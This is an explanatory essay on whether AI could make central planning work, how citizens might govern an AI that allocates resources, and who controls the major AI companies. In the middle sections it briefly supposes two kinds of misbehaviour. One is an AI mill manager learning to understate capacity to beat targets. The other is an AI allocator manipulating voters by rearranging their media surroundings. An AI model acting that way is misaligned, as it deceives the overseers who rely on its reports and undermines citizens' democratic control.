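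Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures showing that large firms have gained market share. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

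The Mrs. Fields case is closer to the model than the sales figures are, because a large firm can still leave decisions to its branches. The sales figures also have other explanations, such as private equity firms buying small businesses to combine them. Almost all of this evidence is about older technology. The one case of an AI in charge is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop made no profit and the model made some absurd choices, though Anthropic has replaced that model several times since.

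Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons decisions might stay decentralized. AI handles common situations better than rare ones, and people can often learn from fewer examples, though the two expect this human advantage to shrink. Distance is a more permanent obstacle, since a signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, and a rover there can't wait for instructions. On Earth the delays are tiny, so they would matter for trading or drone combat but not for deciding where to build a factory. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. Local decisions may also work better during turbulent periods, which could include the transition to AGI.

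In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions where the knowledge is held. He points out that the headquarters of a franchise often has the tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, while the local work follows a manual. AI could give the headquarters' knowledge to the café managers, who might then leave and run their cafés independently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow this way, but they think coordination would still favour the centre where λ is high and α is low.

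Goldfarb also expects AI to let one person do the work of whole departments. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Generative AI has spread quickly, and 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using it by late 2024. Amazon and Shopify already give small sellers access to logistics and payment systems that only large companies once had.

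These examples support Goldfarb on who makes everyday decisions more than on who has control. A seller on Amazon chooses her products and prices, but Amazon decides how customers find her and can remove her from the site. Wide use of AI also doesn't guarantee wide access to the best systems, since OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve some of theirs for approved customers. Goldfarb's argument would be stronger if people could run AI of similar quality on machines they controlled.

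### From a firm to a whole economy

Goldfarb doubts that a model of one organisation can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The biggest difference between a firm and a socialist economy is that the firm has a market around it. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because other companies also bid for land, lorries and steel, which gives these things a price. Mises argued in 1920 that the internal accounts of large companies depend on prices from outside. He also thought that state-owned enterprises in a market economy improved mainly by copying private firms or buying better equipment from them. A planner that owned everything would have no outside prices to use and no private firms to copy.

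Computation looks like the easiest obstacle for AI to remove. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and a fierce critic of socialism, writes in a foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and more than 90 million work quotas. He repeats another Soviet economist's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully checked plan for one year. Supporters of planning reply that better computers and methods can solve much larger problems. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts with a list of the goods the planners want and assumes they control all the means of production. The task is then to find the division of resources that would produce those goods. A reader commenting on a Cosmos Institute essay argues that conventional optimisation software may suit this task better than language models do, but doubts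 that it could handle a whole economy.

This way of setting up the problem leaves out how a public would choose the list, and it assumes that the planners already know what each factory can do. Gathering that knowledge takes far more communication than a market needs. If a household can buy between zero and nine units of each of ten goods, there are ten billion possible baskets, and a planner who wanted the household's full preferences would need it to rank them all. In a market, the household sees ten prices and chooses ten quantities. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites a 1974 proof by Mount and Reiter that no system can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use. In 1982 Jordan showed that no other system can reach them with as little. These results show that markets need little information, but they don't rule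 out planning, because a planner with enormous capacity could handle the extra information.

Greater capacity wouldn't help with information that nobody has yet. This point is central to the economist Daron Acemoglu's defence of Hayek, whom he reads as concerned with how an economy creates information as well as how it uses it (Acemoglu 2023). Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* similarly criticises supporters of planning for treating Hayek's argument as a point about slow data transmission. On this view, a planner who had recorded everything people knew would still not know what a household would pay for a robot that doesn't exist, because the household doesn't know either.

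Lange gave a version of this example in his essay on computers, observing that people wanted television sets only after somebody had created a television industry, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if investment changes what people want, today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, and a planner should use calculated future prices instead. Private investors have the same difficulty, since they can't observe demand for a product that doesn't exist yet. But many of them can back different guesses at once, and those who guess badly lose their own money. An AI planner could copy part of this by funding several rival designs and selling a few thousand of each at different prices. That would improve on Soviet planning, but the planner would be using a market to find out what consumers want. It would also decide alone which ideas to try and when to stop funding a failure.

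Deciding how much to invest in total is simpler. Lange thought consumers under socialism would lose their influence over total investment. Lerner replied that a state bank could pay interest on savings, and planners could set investment according to how much people chose to save. An AI could easily set investment this way.

People might also lie to the planner. Suppose a steel mill can make 1,000 tonnes a month, but its manager reports 800. She gets an easier target and looks good when she beats it. Jacek Kochanowicz, in an introduction to Mises's essay, summarises Hayek's objection that Lange's scheme would need an army of controllers to check managers' calculations. Badly chosen rewards also encourage waste. Maltsev describes Soviet firms whose planned profit was a percentage of their costs. At 10 per cent, a firm that spent 200 roubles on a job earned 20, while one that did the same job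 for 100 earned 10.

AI could help with monitoring, since sensors in the mill would show its true output and an AI manager need not have a career to protect. However, sensors do not measure what the mill could have produced with more effort or a better method, and an AI manager might learn to understate the mill's capacity if its training rewarded it for beating targets. In the café example, a manager whose knowledge protects her position has a reason to teach the recording system as little as possible. Human managers would matter less after AGI, but households would still make requests of the planner, and their AI assistants could work out which exaggerations got them the most.

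AI could make an economy harder to plan even as it makes planners more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, in which machines multiply the contingencies that other machines have to consider. If a planner has to check how each pair of activities affects the other, 1,000 activities make about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 activities make about 50 million, so a tenfold increase in computing power would not keep up with a tenfold increase in activities. Not every pair matters, though. A planner could also forbid some of the new activities, but then people would lose whatever those activities would have produced.

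Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, concludes that AI may improve planning within firms, platforms and governments, but that such planning works best inside a competitive market. That seems the safer reading of the evidence so far, because every successful case of computerised planning that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe operated within a market. The evidence doesn't show that an AGI planner would fail, because none has existed yet. A country could test AI planning gradually by letting an AI allocate resources in one sector while other sectors kept market prices.

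Acemoglu also objects that even a planner with perfect information could use it to harm people. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, it happened because Stalin used his knowledge of the region to extract as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated. A better planning system might have let Stalin take even more.

### A giant firm or a state

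The headquarters in the café model could be a ministry or a private company. If AI lets a ministry coordinate a thousand factories, it lets a company do so too, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. They mention writers who see the vast scale of planning within companies such as Walmart as evidence that socialist planning could work. The same evidence suggests that a private owner could do the planning. In 1945 Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it.

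Acemoglu thinks AI poses a deeper challenge to Hayek than the prospect of a computer that could plan a socialist economy. Hayek expected markets to keep information and decisions dispersed, but in 2023 Acemoglu saw Google and Microsoft centralising information as they led the development of AI. He concluded that keeping an economy decentralised might now require more regulation. Leaving the largest AI companies alone could therefore be a mistake for someone who follows Hayek because he wanted decisions to stay dispersed.

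Mises's argument also implies a limit on how large a private planner should grow. Suppose Harrow, the AI company from the earlier example, owns one of the country's twenty steel mills. It can compare its costs with the market price and close the mill if buying steel is cheaper. If Harrow buys all twenty, it no longer has a domestic price for comparison. It could use foreign prices, as a socialist state could, but only while other countries had markets of their own. If Harrow owned nearly everything, it would have the same trouble with its railway as Mises's planners.

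Until then, Harrow would have one advantage over a state planner with a legal monopoly. If it centralised too much and its products got worse, its customers could go elsewhere and its rivals would grow. That protection would be weakest when Harrow had few rivals, which is also when its mistakes would affect the most people. Private ownership doesn't guarantee competition, and a state that owned twenty steel mills could make them compete with each other.

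## How citizens could decide what an AI allocates

An AI that allocated a country's resources would need goals as well as information. Exact data on what every steel mill could produce would not determine whether the steel should go into hospitals or power stations. If the public governed the AI, citizens would have to decide such questions together, and they would disagree. No voting rule can remove all the difficulties this causes. Experiments since 2022 suggest that AI can help small groups find rules and statements that most members like. In each experiment, though, researchers or a company chose the question and decided what to do with the answer.

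### Three voters and three budgets

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose one of three budgets for a public AI. One spends mostly on hospitals, one on power stations and one on cash payments. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ana: hospitals, power, cash
- Ben: power, cash, hospitals
- Chloe: cash, hospitals, power

If three citizens vote on whether an AI's budget should go to hospitals, power or cash, there may be no budget that the majority wants. For example, Ana and Chloe may prefer hospitals to power, Ana and Ben power to cash, and Ben and Chloe cash to hospitals. Each budget then loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described these majority cycles in 1785.

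A chair could get a decision by putting two budgets to a vote and then putting the winner against the third. Hospitals beat power, power beats cash, and cash beats hospitals, so the budget held back for the second vote always wins. If hospitals face power first, for example, hospitals win and then lose to cash. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any result she likes from honest voters, and an AI system that set the agenda could do the same.

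Voters can also vote strategically. When the first vote is between hospitals and power, Ana gets her last choice, cash, if she votes for her favourite, hospitals. If she votes for power instead, it beats hospitals and then cash, and she gets her second choice.

Cycles don't arise if the budgets differ only in how much they spend on hospitals and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from her ideal amount. The middle voter's ideal then beats every alternative. But cycles are hard to avoid when voters divide money among themselves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have $300 to divide and each cares only about their own share. An equal split of $100 each loses to $150 each for Ana and Ben and nothing for Chloe. That loses to $200 for Ben and $100 for Chloe. Whatever the split, two of them can gain by taking from the third.

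### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and produce a consistent ranking for the group. He asked for such a rule to meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
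- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of them. Majority voting between pairs fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. Scoring rules avoid cycles but break the condition about pairs. Suppose voters give two points to their favourite budget, one to the next and none to the last. Three voters rank hospitals first, power second and cash last, and two rank power first, cash second and hospitals last. Power wins with seven points, against six for hospitals and two for cash. Without the cash budget, hospitals beat power by three votes to two. Under a rule like this, someone who can add an option with no chance of winning may be able to decide which budget wins.

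The theorem applies to a neural network that combines rankings as much as to a show of hands, however much computing power the network has. It shows that no rule can guarantee all of these properties in every case, not that democracy is impossible or that most votes are arbitrary. A country could reasonably accept a rule that occasionally breaks one of the properties.

The theorem also covers only rankings. A rule could escape it by counting how strongly people feel, but then people would have a reason to exaggerate. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that rankings invite strategic voting too, unless the rule has some other serious defect, such as letting one person decide the outcome. Charging people can sometimes give them a reason to be honest. For example, when the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, a rational bidder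 bids what the item is worth to her. But using prices to set public priorities would give rich citizens more say, which is a problem if the aim is to give everyone a say.

### A rule that players voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to a popular vote on an AI's allocation rule. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to design a rule that people would vote for.

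Groups of four played an investment game over ten rounds. In each round, the players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player in each group always received 10 coins per round. The other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

The AI's rule competed against three that correspond to familiar political positions. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone 6.8. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in, which is 8 for the rich player and 6.4 for each of the others. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so the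 rich player gets 3.9 and the others get 7.8 each.

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, and in a preliminary experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example finishes the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 if she had contributed nothing. Among real players under this rule, the poorer ones learned to give more but the rich ones didn't.

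Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people in earlier games. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The simulated players tended to vote for whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because that best predicted how people voted.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule before voting for one of the two. The paper reports 2,508 participants in the contests against the three political rules, but the votes it reports for those contests add up to 3,260.

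| Rival | People voting | Share preferring the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It helped people who started with less and harshly penalised free riders. As inequality grew, its share of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule fell from 64.5 per cent when everyone started with 10 coins to 47.4 per cent in the most unequal groups, which was statistically a tie.

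The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. When starting coins were unequal, the version trained on self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player then stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less, although favouring the poorer three seems like a way to win a majority.

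### Votes or output

Later work at DeepMind by Tacchetti and colleagues addressed the worry that the researchers' choice of rival rules had shaped the result. Their method starts with a random rule, collects votes on it, trains an improved rule, then repeats these steps. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong ones designed by people.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a game that more closely resembles managing an economy over time. A rule allocates resources from a pool of up to 200 units, and four players decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, but an empty pool never recovers. In the first experiment, 640 people played for 40 rounds. When the rule gave everyone equal amounts, only 5 per cent of groups kept the pool going to the end. When it gave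 players resources in proportion to what they had last returned, 60 per cent of pools survived, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded.

The AI's rule produced about 150 per cent more total earnings than the proportional rule, with less inequality. It shared more equally when the pool was full. When people returned nothing, it typically cut them off for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. The team then wrote a simple formula to imitate the rule. With R units in the pool, the formula shares a fraction (R/200)^22 of the money equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned. It shares all of a full pool equally, but only about one-third of a pool of 190 units, and it divides a pool of 150 almost entirely by contribution.

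The AI's goal in 2022 was to win votes. This time the researchers had it maximise the players' total earnings. Players earned more in total under a retrained version of the AI than under the simple formula, but they were less equal, and they clearly preferred the formula. They were also given a fuller explanation of the formula than of the AI, whose description gave only its goal, so it is hard to know how much they were voting for equality and how much for a rule they understood.

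No independent team seems to have repeated the 2022 votes, but other researchers have studied different versions of the game. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a learned rule can sustain cooperation when each person shares resources with only some of the others. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) deals more directly with public money, using budgets that residents of Aarau in Switzerland and Toulouse in France had voted on. Simulated voters, trained by reinforcement learning, reached results with higher and more equal satisfaction scores than the real elections, partly by giving more support to low-cost projects. A simulation cannot show whether the residents would have accepted those results in place of their own.

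Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, criticise AI researchers for calling work on voting and social choice "democratic" with little regard for the word's political meaning. Tacchetti and colleagues partly agree, writing that training an AI on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Koster and colleagues had denied that their results supported government by AI, and wanted elected people to keep control of policy.

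### Drafting what a group agrees on

Votes record what people want before anyone has tried to persuade them. Another DeepMind team, which included some of the same researchers, tested whether AI could help people reach agreement through deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. Members chose among the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

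The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms as well as the majority's view. The team got similar results with a representative British citizens' assembly.

This is encouraging, but agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a budget. A group could agree that "hospitals need more investment" but disagree about which power station to cancel. The machine also selected which drafts people saw, which gave it some of the power the chair had over Ana, Ben and Chloe.

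Public input has changed the rules of a company's AI model at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to suggest principles for a chatbot as part of a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, selected ones with broad support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

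About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on each, and the two models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. On these measures, involving non-experts didn't make the model noticeably worse. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

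### From four players to a country

Participants in the 2022 game earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, so they could lose little money by choosing badly. They could also try both rules before voting. A country choosing between economic systems cannot do that, but it could run pilots or simulate the alternatives. Simulated players predicted human behaviour well in the 2025 game, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of past behaviour can miss changes that a whole group makes together, such as when so many people had telephones that everyone else wanted one.

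The design of the 2022 game ruled out strategic voting. Players voted for one of two rules, and a lottery weighted by their votes picked the rule for the final rounds. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance, so voting for your favourite always improved its odds. A national budget has many more options, and few governments would choose one by lottery, so Ana would again have a reason to vote against her favourite. People could also try to influence the AI's training. A steel company in a pilot scheme might act as though it would close without cheap electricity, hoping that the final rule would give it cheap power.

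Minorities would be in more danger than the game suggests. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could let a majority mistreat a minority, and suggest building protections into the AI's objective, much as law protects minorities now. In their game, the rich player was outnumbered three to one but had some protection because everyone lost when she stopped contributing. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most minorities would have no contribution to withhold. A vote-maximising AI could then take from them without shrinking the fund, and, as the $300 example shows, some majority would always stand to gain.

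The AI might also influence the voters. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, let an AI recommend which players in a cooperation game should be connected. Cooperation reached 77.7 per cent by the end, compared with 42.8 per cent where the connections stayed fixed. The effect was benign, but an allocator that also ran the media or social networks could presumably change how people voted in the same way, by rearranging their surroundings. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* similarly objects that proposals for external democratic control underestimate how far AI already shapes democratic processes.

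Players in the 2022 game didn't know which referee was the AI, and knowing might have changed their votes or their behaviour. In the games reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people's decisions led to lower payoffs when they dealt with an AI than with a person, averaging 0.65 against 0.69 on the study's index. The difference is small, and hiding the AI's role from an electorate to avoid it would hardly be acceptable.

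### Inputs and control

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, make a more basic objection in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024): "Democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." Whoever invites the input also decides which questions are open. Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns at many points, such as the choice of training data, and they think the billions invested in a company will then determine its agenda. They would start by asking whether the public wants AGI at all, a question that no company has put to a vote.

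In both Collective Constitutional AI and the DeepMind games, the organizers made key decisions. Anthropic decided to hold the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, helped choose which statements were kept and adopted one principle from it. In the DeepMind games, players could vote for a rule, but the researchers decided to replace votes with total earnings as the AI's goal.

Suppose Harrow, the AI company from the earlier example, asks 1,000 citizens whether its AI should rank factory sites by their return over five years or thirty, but doesn't ask whether the money should go into factories at all. The citizens choose thirty. The founder could keep using five years anyway, or adopt thirty and quietly change it back a year later.

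Binding control would let citizens put that question on the agenda themselves. A law would require Harrow to carry out their decision, and inspectors could read the AI's instructions to check that Harrow had complied. Citizens or their representatives could later reverse the decision, and could replace the people running the system if they ignored it.

Citizens would need a say in the AI's design as well as its budget, because earlier technical choices affect how it uses the money. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify decisions that could take collective input throughout a system's development, from whether to build it to its data, labels, architecture and training objectives. They also want a democratic decision on how much weight each group's preferences get. They suggest that civil society organisations or regulators could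 represent the public on technical points, since most people aren't experts. Those intermediaries would then hold much of the control, so citizens would also need a way to remove them.

A public that can make binding decisions for an AI can bind it to a mistake, whereas a company can ignore foolish public advice. Citizens couldn't vote on every delivery of steel, but they could set minimum standards and limits, such as a guaranteed level of health care and a cap on energy use, and let the AI allocate resources within them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) favours such goals, with enough for everyone and caps on resources, over maximum growth. Guaranteed minimums would also give minorities some protection if changing them took more than a bare majority. Like Hart's contracts, though, these rules wouldn't cover every case, and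 somebody would have to decide the rest.

Citizens might also stop using the control they had. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to let it choose priorities as well as carry them out. They add that people have a poor record of supervising automated systems when it matters. One remedy would be to make the AI's main goals expire unless voters renewed them every few years, though voters who were happy with the results might renew the goals without reading them.

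## Who controls the AI companies now

Founders, a trust or a charitable foundation formally control the largest American AI developers, and most of these controllers own only a small part of the company. Citizens do not set the goals of any leading AI system today, and neither do most shareholders. The US government can tax the developers, restrict their products, stop buying from them and, in an emergency, give them some orders. It can use these powers more easily to block or penalise a company's decision than to make the decision itself.

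### How a tenth of the shares can carry most of the votes

Shareholders in an American company elect its directors and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, which sets out the rights of each class of share. They seldom vote on what the company should build. The directors appoint the chief executive and supervise management. Anyone who can elect most of the directors therefore ultimately controls most decisions, though they may have to replace the board to do so.

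Dual-class companies give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares, and her shares carry ten votes each while the outside investors' shares carry one. She has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6 per cent, so she can elect every director, but she receives only a tenth of the dividends. Under this arrangement, a founder who owns more than one-eleventh of the company has a majority of the votes.

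If the company raises money by selling 200 more one-vote shares, she is left with 47.6 per cent of the votes and loses control. If it sells non-voting shares instead, she keeps her 52.6 per cent. Even if it sold 1,000 of them, she would keep that majority with 5 per cent of the dividends.

Investors dislike a founder controlling a company while owning few of its shares, because she bears little of the cost of her mistakes. Suppose a project would lose the company $10 million but bring her fame that she values at $2 million. If she owned a tenth of the shares, she would bear $1 million of the loss and go ahead, whereas if she owned half, she would bear $5 million and drop the project. But a founder whom investors can't remove is also free to turn down short-term profits, including for the sake of safety.

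Dual-class share structures, which can give founders extra votes, have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be better able to demand extra votes. The figures also measure investors' gains, which could differ from what was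 good for everyone else.

### Founders at Meta, Google and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned 13.4 per cent of the company and controlled 60.6 per cent of its votes in October 2026, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. That month, Meta announced it would give shareholders one non-voting share for each share they owned. It could then sell more non-voting shares to pay for AI, on a scale it called "unprecedented", without reducing Zuckerberg's control. A special committee proposed that he lose his extra votes if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. Zuckerberg indicated he would not support this.

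Zuckerberg's voting majority was not in immediate danger. Nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, so on the October figures Meta could have issued about 1.2 billion more one-vote shares, increasing its total by nearly half, before he fell below 50 per cent of the votes. The new non-voting shares may matter more for his own finances. He would lose his majority if he sold a little under a third of his existing shares, but he can sell non-voting shares and keep every vote. Under an agreement with Meta, he could freely sell only a fifth of the non-voting shares at first.

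Some shareholders sued to block the plan, complaining that Zuckerberg "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). In early November the Delaware Chancery Court rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the plan's start date of 19 January (Rutz (2026), *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). A trial in April will determine whether the plan can go ahead (Scott (2026), *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*). A deal lawyer writing in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) expects Meta to fare better than Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add control seven years after it listed, because Zuckerberg's votes were already in Meta's charter. Even if the shareholders win, Zuckerberg will keep his current voting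 majority.

Google set the precedent for Meta's plan. It announced non-voting shares in 2012 and issued them in 2014, after settling a shareholder lawsuit. In 2025, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still had just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for more independence after Google bought the laboratory in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anyone who wanted to change Gemini through a shareholder vote would have to buy Alphabet shares and win over at least one of the two founders.

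SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI developer xAI, also went public in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. SpaceX also leases out computing capacity, so Musk has power over both an AI developer and machines that other companies rent.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

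Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its charter gives that purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

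The company therefore added a trust meant to hold directors to the public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The public does not elect the trustees, who in October 2026 included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. One of the five seats was empty at the time.

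According to the Legal 500 lawyer, the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave special control only to the trust. A later draft added a single Class F share for the seven founders, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and also pays no dividends. Ordinary investors, who could buy Class A shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, share the other 49.9 per cent however many shares they own. The founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders and the trust can together elect the entire board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

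Anthropic's seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own shares at 1.6 per cent of the total votes, so with the Class F share, all seven voting together would have about 61 per cent. Four of the seven can decide how to use that share, and if no majority agrees, it votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who won a shareholder vote would need more than one election to replace the board.

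Neither special share lets its holder instruct Claude, Anthropic's AI model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they thought the company was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace the directors they had chosen, and the new majority could dismiss Amodei or stop the release. That would be a powerful threat if the trustees learned of the danger early enough and were willing to act, but both conditions depend on what managers tell them. The founders include the chief executive, the president and the chief scientist, so they also have operational control that the trust lacks.

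Fortune (2026) reports a warning from Fried and Reiter about such guardians. Unilever let an independent board protect the social mission of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand it had bought. When the board tried to end sales in territories controlled by Israel, Unilever overrode it and gave a licensee the permanent right to sell there. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because no parent company can overrule it or sell the business. But the example suggests that people who lose money because of a guardian's decision will look for ways round it.

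Business partners may also influence AI companies without holding votes. Amazon and Google own non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, and Google agreed to provide $30 billion in financing while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Google also competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips. A supplier that could delay deliveries might have more influence over Anthropic's managers than an investor with 2 per cent of the votes.

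### OpenAI's foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and, unlike Anthropic's trust, also owns a large part of the company it controls. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation, its parent, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company. Microsoft received about 27 per cent without that right. The foundation's stake has probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has raised more money, including $122 billion in one round, according to Gulf News. The foundation's power over the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

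The foundation has a duty to put its mission first, but it also has a reason to want profits, which it can spend on its charitable work. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation, so they were largely supervising themselves. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees charities registered there, set conditions for accepting the reorganisation plan. One was that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

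OpenAI had already shown that the people with formal control of a company can lack actual control. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees had no votes, but they were as hard to replace as the twelve engineers at Harrow, the imaginary AI company. If AI systems could do the employees' work, a future board would face less resistance when it dismissed a chief executive, and so would a chief executive who ignored the staff's objections.

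### Gifts of profits and gifts of control

Several of these companies or their leaders have promised to share their wealth. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups directly, perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

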